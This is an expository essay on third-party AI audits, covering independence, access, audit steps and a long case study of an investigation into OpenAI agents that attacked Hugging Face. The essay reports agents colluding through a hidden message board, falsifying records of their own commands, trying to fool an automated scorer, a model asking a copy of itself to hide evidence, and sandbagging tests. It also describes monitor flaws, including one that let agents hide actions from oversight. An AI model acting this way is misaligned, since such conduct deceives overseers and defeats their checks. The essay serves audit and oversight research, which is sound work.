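# Third-party AI audits under company influence, fluent outputs and time pressure

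## What a third-party AI audit is and where it can fail

A third-party AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by people outside that company. The auditors compare what they find with a claim the company has made, a law or a technical standard, and report to people who cannot check for themselves, such as customers, investors, insurers and governments. Accountants and aircraft certifiers have done similar work for decades, but it is new in AI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that in late September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Weeks later, nobody had settled who would pay the auditors, how much they would see or to whom they would report, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers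 are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Three things can weaken such an audit. The audited company can influence the audit's terms and findings. Fluent output, meaning text that is clear, confident and well organised whether or not it is correct, can be mistaken for evidence. And the deadline can leave too little time for the work.

### Audits, evaluations, internal reviews and certificates

People in AI use the word "audit" loosely. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to the system around it, and found that nearly two-thirds proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. They also note that work called AI auditing often lacks independent oversight. Aerospace certifiers use the word more strictly, requiring an outside auditor who follows a traceable process tied to a standard.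 The tests must also match the level of the fault, so a suspected fault in the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of an audit of a leading AI developer. A qualified party uses evidence to systematically examine the organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that it can assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The paper defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation running it. Researchers usually do this by giving a model a set of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. A score on a hacking test, for example, is the result of an evaluation. An outsider does audit work by checking that the company ran the test as described,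 on the model it later released, and followed its own rule for responding to that score.

Developers describe a narrower role for outside assessments. In a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes them as a way to confirm a company's evaluations or claims, add some independence of method and supplement its expertise, "where appropriate". The company's internal assessment comes first, and the outside assessment complements it.

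An internal review is the same sort of examination by the company's own staff. It has real advantages, as Farley and Lansang (2025) explain in *AI Auditing*: the reviewers sit close to the system, can question the engineers directly and raise few worries about trade secrets. An internal review at Amazon in 2015 stopped the company from deploying a discriminatory résumé-screening system. But the company also picks the standard and decides whether anyone outside ever reads the result. The US Commerce Department agency NTIA, in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), judged internal evaluations more mature than independent ones at the time and still thought them unlikely to be enough, partly because a company may be more forgiving of itself than an outsider would be. (Farley and Lansang reserve "third-party" for researchers who examine a system without the company's knowledge or approval, and call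 hired outsiders "external auditors". Most other writers call both groups third parties.)

A certificate is a public statement that a product or organisation met some standard. It may be based on an audit, but the buyer sees only the mark, not the reasoning. In AI the bigger problem is that a certificate can quickly go out of date, because a company can change the model, the filters around it or the tools it can use within days of the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and deployment route it is based on, and to lapse or drop a grade when one of those changes materially.

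### Who does the work

The field is small. NPR reports one estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and a few of them come up often. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests models and has reviewed a company's own risk report. Apollo Research, another small group, assesses models' capabilities and flags misbehaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how audits should run. Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works there. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release, and its testing alongside a US counterpart has found safety problems that developers then fixed. Much of these bodies' work is evaluation, and only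 some of it amounts to an audit.

### Independence and access

An auditor's independence depends partly on money. Brundage and colleagues argue that lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, that pay should not depend on audit results, and that no single client should supply too much of an audit firm's revenue. Other professions set the revenue limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which may be unworkable in an industry with so few clients.

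Third-party status also depends on control. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) covers outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. Its signatories want these embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control. They would exclude any organisation that a leading AI company owns or governs, or that has other significant business with one.

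Critics doubt that such rules address the main problem. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the Forum's earlier evaluation standard from December 2025, cannot deal with companies using future access as leverage. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one, whatever the payment terms. Brundage and colleagues concede much the same point. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Independence is better thought of as a matter of degree, so simply calling an auditor "independent" gives readers little information.

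There are three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does. Gray-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as its intermediate reasoning text or the raw scores from which it derives each next word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers that training produced), the architecture and the training data. Most outside evaluators have only black-box access. An audit of a company also needs access to decision records, incident reports and staff, because even full access to the weights would not reveal that a manager had overridden the release rule.

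### The four steps of an audit

The company and the auditor begin by agreeing on the scope: the systems, dates and questions the audit will cover. The company has the most influence at this stage because using it takes the least effort. For example, a company might invite an audit of its public chatbot while its engineers use a more capable model, with wider permissions, in-house. Every sentence in the report could be true and the report could still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part as if it stood for the whole. In another form they describe, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may enable harm once engineers connect it to a chain of tools. In a third, a company may protect its public interface well but its stored weights badly, and a thief who has the weights can run the model without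 any of the public safeguards. Such errors are likely because evaluators often test models alone. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and 3% to the full system.

Next the auditor gathers evidence by running tests, reading documents and interviewing staff. Short deadlines can limit this work. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model before release, but got four. AEF-1 states that at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio cut down what it assessed, so the deadline also narrowed the audit's scope. Evaluators would face such choices even with a generous client because, as UK AISI notes, they have limited money, people and time. The company can also shape the evidence by choosing which records to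 hand over, or by offering an attestation (a formal statement that the auditor has not checked) instead of the records.

Audit evidence can still be flawed when auditors have more access. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. An accurate record of the test is then a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

Then someone has to judge what the evidence means, and fluent output can mislead them. Suppose an auditor with 4,000 pages of logs and meeting notes uses an analysis agent, an AI system that reads and summarises evidence. The agent writes a clear paragraph saying that the safety team approved the release in line with company policy, and cites the approval form. The form exists, but it is dated two days after the release. An auditor who reads only the paragraph will record a false verdict of compliance,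 and a tight deadline makes it less likely that anyone opens the form. A polished safety document written by the company's staff can mislead in the same way.

The last stage is the report. The company normally sees a draft so that it can correct errors of fact and point out trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. It can also use this review to soften the result. For example, it might have a paragraph on a failed safeguard removed as confidential, leaving only a vague reference to "areas for improvement" in the public version. SecureBio tries to guard against this with two rules. Developers have no authority to redact results to hide unfavourable findings, and where SecureBio itself redacts, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

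Even without pressure from the company's lawyers at this stage, a hired auditor may lean towards narrow and positive findings in the hope of another contract, as Farley and Lansang point out. They use "audit washing" to mean selective publication that draws attention away from the harm an audit was meant to reduce. Their example is the hiring-software company HireVue, which drew criticism for releasing selected findings from an audit that was already limited. A good report makes audit washing harder by listing what the auditors left out and why, including any refusal of access. It should also state how much confidence its conclusions deserve. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades for this, called AI Assurance Levels.

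### An illustrative model

The four steps form a chain, and some simple arithmetic shows what that implies. Take one serious fault. The chance that the audit reports it equals the chance that the scope covers it, times the chance that the auditor then sees the evidence of it, times the chance that the auditor recognises the evidence for what it is, times the chance that the finding reaches the published report. With invented values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9:

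0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45

The audit misses the fault more often than it reports it, even though no single step looks bad. We can lower one factor at a time by 0.2, keeping the others fixed.

| Change | Chance that the audit reports the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| Narrower scope (0.9 to 0.7) | 0.35 |
| Less evidence seen (0.8 to 0.6) | 0.34 |
| Poorer recognition (0.7 to 0.5) | 0.32 |
| More withheld from publication (0.9 to 0.7) | 0.35 |

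An equal drop in any one of the four factors lowers the overall chance most at the weakest step, because the drop is multiplied by the other three factors, and their product is largest there. The overall chance also can't exceed the weakest factor. An auditor who recognised 70% of the faults in front of them would report no more than 70%, even if every other step were perfect. If all four factors fell by 0.2, the overall chance would fall to about 0.15.

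The numbers are made up, and the table treats the factors as independent, which they are not. SecureBio's four-day limit reduced both the scope and the time for evidence. Improving one factor can also harm another. If the auditor widens the scope to cover everything (1.0) without extra days, and the chance of seeing the evidence drops to 0.6 as a result, the product falls from 0.45 to 0.38. Each factor also has to describe only the faults that got through the step before it. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and always get through two given steps, while the other half are well hidden and never get through either. Each step's average is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the true chance of getting through both is 0.5.

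The model also leaves out false alarms. It counts a fault that the company quietly repairs during the audit as a failure to report, which is reasonable for someone relying on the published report but too harsh for someone who mainly cares whether the system is now safe.

### Why it is hard to tell how well audits work

Putting numbers into that formula requires knowing how many serious faults there were to find, which almost nobody ever knows. An auditor who reports nine faults may have found nine of ten or nine of a hundred. An audit that finds no faults is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on testing and risks that accompanied the model, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

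Researchers can estimate the unknown total number of faults by planting some of their own. If an experimenter hides 20 known faults in a set of records and the auditor finds 12, the detection rate is 60%. If the auditor also finds 30 genuine faults at the same rate, there were probably about 50 genuine faults in total. The estimate depends on the planted faults being as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange when someone has deliberately concealed some of the real ones.

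Having two auditors examine the same system separately can also help estimate how many faults have been missed. If the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second auditor found half of the first one's faults. A fair guess is that the second auditor's 15 are also half of the total, which would be 30. Together they found 25, so perhaps five remain. This works only if the two auditors miss faults independently. If both receive the same edited log or read the same persuasive summary, they will tend to overlook the same faults. Their lists will then agree closely and the estimate will be too low, so agreement between auditors under the same pressure can be falsely reassuring.

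The remaining evidence comes from other industries, where missed faults have had time to come to light. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues trace the crashes in part to control software that went into service without adequate review, and Brundage and colleagues take them as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Enron and Wirecard are examples from accounting. These cases are skewed towards disaster, since a fault that an inspector catches in time seldom makes the news. Error rates from company accounts also cannot be applied to AI systems, which change far more often and for which there is still no agreed measure of how large a change should trigger a new audit. Older industries offer more credible evidence on the direction of an effect, such as whether auditors report differently when the company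 under audit no longer chooses and pays them.

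## The August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents

There is one documented case in AI in which company influence, fluent outputs and time pressure all affected the same investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation began to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took about a week to find out (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

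OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, for an outside analysis. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* noted that this step was voluntary. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked under contract to METR. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and the conditions under which the three studied it. The work was narrower than a full audit because they were reconstructing a single incident and nobody asked them to judge OpenAI against a standard, but an auditor could easily face the same conditions.

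### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to the internal software store that the agents later used for their messages, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The investigators could check the end date against the transcripts and Hugging Face's account, but confirming the start date was outside their remit. Almost everything they read was from 7 July or later.

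These dates suit an account of the attack on Hugging Face but leave out a good deal about OpenAI. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Between 13 and 19 July they gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, according to Platformer, which cited OpenAI's own report. The cut-off also limited what the outside report could say about events inside the window. Wijk and colleagues never saw the agents complete one of the agents' largest joint projects. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said she learned from OpenAI's published report that agents running on a different model had found the earlier work on 19 July and completed it. The outside report isn't wrong on this point, since it limits its statements to the period in scope, but someone who read only that report would think the project had failed.

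On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what key actions they took and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed what they did, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The other six resemble questions that METR had published in a post on how outsiders might investigate such incidents. The agreement left out that post's questions about whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

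Most of the agreed questions were therefore about the agents, while most of the excluded ones concerned the company. An outsider could fully answer all seven agreed questions without saying whether OpenAI had monitored its agents properly. According to Forlini, OpenAI's own 37-page report makes clear that its monitoring was inadequate, but the investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. OpenAI's extra question was still reasonable. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the permitted route, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat.

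About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators therefore could not test explanations in the most direct way, by running the model again with one condition changed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. The investigators could do neither. They also could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted. The investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise, but they had no separate copy for comparison.

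### Control over the published text

The agreement let the investigators describe its scope and terms in broad outline. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues mention no rule like SecureBio's against redacting unfavourable findings. The private version of their report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI let them quote only thirty verbatim in the public version, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model was trained and used.

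Some redactions make the investigators' reasoning harder to check. For example, they calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the message board. They estimated that the loss of actual activity was 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons for thinking the first figure too high. Readers have to take the lower figure on trust, although a separate test gave a consistent result. The investigators state at the start of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. This is some reassurance because they saw the full text, but it would be stronger if they had been free to publish over the company's objection.

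OpenAI also commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the investigators made edits in response. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR needs to stay on good terms with companies, and say they knew while writing that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say these considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

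Few evaluators have been so open about this, and the admission should make readers trust the authors' candour more. It also supports Bak-Coleman's point about the leverage of future access. The most likely effect is on emphasis and wording, since a description of how cooperative the company was is easier to soften than a count of agents. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell which passages changed.

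METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it estimated was worth roughly $400,000. METR had no use for this access outside the investigation, but it meant that the company under examination supplied the main tool for examining it. OpenAI also controlled how fast METR could run the models. At the investigators' request, it raised their limit from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. It turned off filters that had been blocking their analysis of hacking material, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth during a busy period.

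### From two days to six

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but the investigators spent six days there over three visits. Their understanding changed a great deal as they received more data.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the agents' activity covered | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
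| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% | Main types of message identified; sophistication of the coordination unclear |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | Large joint projects, a leading coordinator and falsified records identified |

On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200. The full copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, on 1 August, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

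Two days later they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader datasets. They also said they were happy to go ahead with the material they had, as long as the report clearly described the gaps. OpenAI took the second option, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything they had asked for, and invited them back to work on the existing material.

During that second visit, the investigators tested how many transcripts were missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find who wrote only three of those. OpenAI later searched harder and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for agents its search had missed,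 the company estimated the true coverage at roughly 30%, and it invited the investigators back to see a more complete set.

The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so comparing them could reveal gaps in either. It also helped explain the gap. OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, which made the sample good for studying the break-in but poor for studying how the agents came to be organised. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for any ExploitGym agent that had interacted with the main message board during the week of the incident. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators then repeated their test on 100 random messages. They found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages and a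 probable or certain author for six more.

Some of the investigators' earlier beliefs were mistaken. The word "PHASEONE" appeared all over the message board, and they had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually the agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. They also discovered that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified records of the commands an agent had run. Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, dates this discovery to the second-to-last day. All the falsifications they found were small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The discovery also mattered for the investigation itself, because the transcripts were its main evidence.

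If OpenAI had kept to the two planned days, the published account would have contained none of this. The investigators would still have said that their data was incomplete, as their first draft did, but they would not have known which facts were missing. A reader warned only of "gaps" would have been unlikely to guess that some of the transcripts were false.

The investigators ran twelve AI searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. Even with six days, they had no time to read and use much of the analysis from several of these searches, including those on large joint projects and team structures. They did one of the message classifications at the last minute and never checked what surrounding text the classifier had received. They also had to leave the data at OpenAI's offices. In one story they added afterwards, an agent seems to have agreed to risk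 its own task for the others, but without the data they could not confirm whether it did.

### Analysis by a model involved in the incident

Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the total to about 10,000 novels. Three people could not read that much, so they gave most of the work to analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The analysis agents often directed large groups of sub-agents and produced well over a thousand pages.

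The volume made it hard to check the work. Transcript excerpts made little sense without a lot of context. The agents' own reports were long and often hard to follow, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators spot-checked as much as they could but "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

The investigators caught some errors. An agent preparing an early chart missed a large amount of data, which the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The search for falsified records missed some, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, and an earlier search for deception had missed the falsification entirely. Results also depended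 heavily on the instructions. Under a narrow reading, 20% of agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had found around 50%.

The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was summarising, a problem that is harder to correct by counting. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval "from the board", which was the message board where the other agents were planning the attack.

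A second opinion made this account worse, and reviewers that run on the same model are likely to share blind spots. The investigators noticed the mistake only because they examined this case themselves. They suspect that other anecdotes in their report, which they could not verify as thoroughly, may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning or exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

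They also could not exclude deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they relied on, had cooperated with other agents in the incident on work it knew to be unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to collude again. They noticed no instance of the model lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected one. In a later, milder post on X, Greenblatt wrote that they had no strong reason to believe the analysis agents would intentionally sabotage the work. Ordinary error and sympathetic framing are much better documented in this investigation than sabotage.

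Some of the AI work held up well under testing. The transcripts had no times attached to individual actions, so the investigators and their agents built a method to estimate them. They tested it by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and comparing each with its estimate. The median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours, though the test was somewhat easy because most known times were close to others. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates agreed to within a few minutes. For summaries of an agent's motives, the investigators had no known answers to compare against, so they could only check them by going back to the transcripts, which the summaries were meant to save them from reading.

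Wijk and colleagues write that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would not have made most of the errors, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Both claims are plausible, and they leave open how much a larger team could have helped. More people could not have read everything, but they could have checked many more of the passages behind the report's anecdotes.

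*How good are slop-vestigators?*, a later benchmark inspired by this case, gives a rough idea of how much such agents miss. It tested models on investigating agent swarms. The best covered up to 51% of the findings on the benchmark's scoring list, and results improved with more time and more capable models. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that a swarm came from a company's internal deployment. This held even when the data was altered to point to Anthropic, so it does not look like a simple bias toward OpenAI, but it would still be a weakness in an investigation of an internal OpenAI test.

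### Criticism and replies

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", "slop" being slang for careless AI-generated text. He wrote that the analysis agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident, missing key details or very hard to understand, and that some parts of the story became reasonably clear only on the final day of the last visit. He still thought the team had worked out the overall course of events and had a fairly good picture of the reasoning of OpenAI's agents on some important topics, such as whether they knew their behaviour was unwanted. He expects such investigations to get harder, because the scale of what agents do is growing faster than better AI is helping investigators.

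Cotra's account is the best argument that the work was worthwhile. She lists five things she had badly wrong at the start, among them the agents' motive. She had assumed they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks, but they already had a way to produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Platformer had made the same mistake and corrected it after the outside report came out. The report was limited to thirty quotations, which is low, but it still gave the public more of the primary evidence than OpenAI did. OpenAI's own account contains essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review of it. Forlini noted that OpenAI's account also omits the specific prompt the company gave the agents.

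Readers on the forum LessWrong were harsher about the terms in their comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and warned that using the same model for analysis would fail catastrophically if models were conspiring. Another argued that no other industry would call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it, stop providing free computing or leave METR out of the next investigation. This commenter praised the investigators' work but blamed OpenAI for imposing the terms and then taking credit for openness. Others noted that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data, and said the result was much better than having only the company's version.

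Readers also asked whether the investigators could have reduced the risk of collusion by using a competitor's model or one with public weights. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI would have allowed it. Such a model might have its own biases, but they would probably have differed from those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have made a second opinion more useful.

The most serious disagreement was over whether the three investigators should have continued at all. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter lumpenspace argued that once they realised the coordination had begun before the period they could examine, they should have asked OpenAI to extend that period, and withdrawn publicly if it refused. The reply was that root causes were outside the scope described in the report, which is accurate but doesn't answer the objection that they should not have accepted such a scope. A better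 defence is that they learned most of what they know on the third visit, which they would have missed if they had left after the second. Another reader thought that METR had some leverage, because the companies had already announced the joint work and a public exit would have embarrassed OpenAI. Nobody knows whether threatening to leave would have got the investigators access to the earlier months. Their timeline records no such threat, and on 3 August they had told OpenAI they were content to proceed with a set of transcripts that later proved to cover less than a third of the activity.

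## The case for auditing by agreement with the company

METR and Redwood could study the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI only because the company let them in. OpenAI set most of the terms, and people who favour audits by agreement acknowledge that this gives a company a good deal of power. But they argue that an evaluator who accepts imperfect terms learns things that nobody can learn from outside, and that better terms may follow once both sides have seen the arrangement work.

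Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at the research organisation GovAI, give the most detailed version of this argument in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They urge leading developers to start hosting embedded evaluators now, before anyone has agreed on standards. They think evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that companies should have to give a reason for refusing a request.

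### Evidence from inside the company

Outsiders have tested unreleased models for years. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies on safety, that it had given several outside groups early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved partway through training). But outsiders can't learn from a checkpoint how the company supervises the hundreds of agents its own engineers use.

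In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read from the computer they run on, made the system misclassify agent traffic. The monitors then became much less likely to examine that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester who could only send prompts to the model would not have found it.

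METR and Redwood ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, separate from the Hugging Face investigation but overlapping with it. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, and the two found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

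Negotiated access can also change how auditors interpret a test result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Apollo gave the model reason to think that a high score might block its release or lead the company to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But Apollo could also read the model's intermediate reasoning, and in 52% of those samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, while it found none in the comparison samples. With only the answers, Apollo would have reported a reassuring result without knowing there was reason to doubt it.

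### Secrets, incidents and room to experiment

Companies worry that evaluators working in their offices will take secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can make deep access safer, since a company that shares sensitive systems over the internet has to trust the evaluator's security. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Bank supervision has similar safeguards. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems, and US law bars some senior examiners from taking paid work at a bank for a year after supervising it.

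Evaluators also take precautions to protect confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

Some of these precautions have a drawback that their supporters say little about. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could log evaluators' activity and check it against the approved scope. A company that does this also learns which records interest the evaluators, possibly before the evaluators have worked out what those records mean.

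Supporters also expect companies to disclose more incidents to evaluators they trust, and there is some evidence for this. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told it about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Charnock and colleagues warn that harsh terms could end such openness while audits remain voluntary, because companies that invite evaluators in take on legal and reputational risks that they could avoid by refusing. They cite a US court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

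To manage those risks, they suggest letting developers check drafts for factual errors and publish a response. They accept that developers will have to bear most of the reputational risk, but they also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such clauses would undermine the arrangement, since a company would be most tempted to leave when the findings were worst. The argument about disclosure is also harder to test than the argument about access. The flaws METR found are on record, but nobody outside the companies can count the incidents that went unreported.

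The remaining argument is that evaluators and companies should try out methods before lawmakers write them into law. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that evaluators' access, reporting and funding are still unsettled, so lawmakers acting today would have to guess at all three. The trials are growing, from one person for three weeks in March to a planned six people for four months in November.

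The terms have also improved in at least one respect. After the summer exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. Both said they expected more transparency in future. Apollo's November agreement, described below, gives Apollo the right to explain redactions. This is modest evidence that parties can learn from a bad clause and drop it, although the company still has to agree each time.

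### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports that his plan included having every leading developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether models behave as intended. Amodei said Anthropic would provide this access whether or not others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support, though Nadella cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house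 AI safety evaluation*.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which turned the general promise into specific conditions. Besides the rules on ownership and editorial control, the signatories asked that evaluators have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff, and be able to go straight to the company's board. They would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect a short list of interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. They also asked that evaluators be protected from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including lawsuits and loss of funding.

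On 22 September, OpenAI set out its own plans for outsiders to examine its safety cases, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety case is a structured argument, built from testable claims, that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence held up and whether its teams had followed the safety case's conditions. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

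The White House accord came a week later. In it, six companies voluntarily pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA were the other three signatories. NPR reported that the accord was a sign the government would not regulate for now. The accord's pledge on auditors is much weaker than Altman's. By NPR's description, a company could keep it by working with a single evaluator on whatever terms the two agreed.

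The difference became important in November, when OpenAI announced its first agreements with embedded evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI wrote that the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Zvi, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought the agreements plausibly met the accord but clearly did not meet the pledge.

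### The November agreements and Anthropic's partnership

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The table compares their terms with those of Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose in September.

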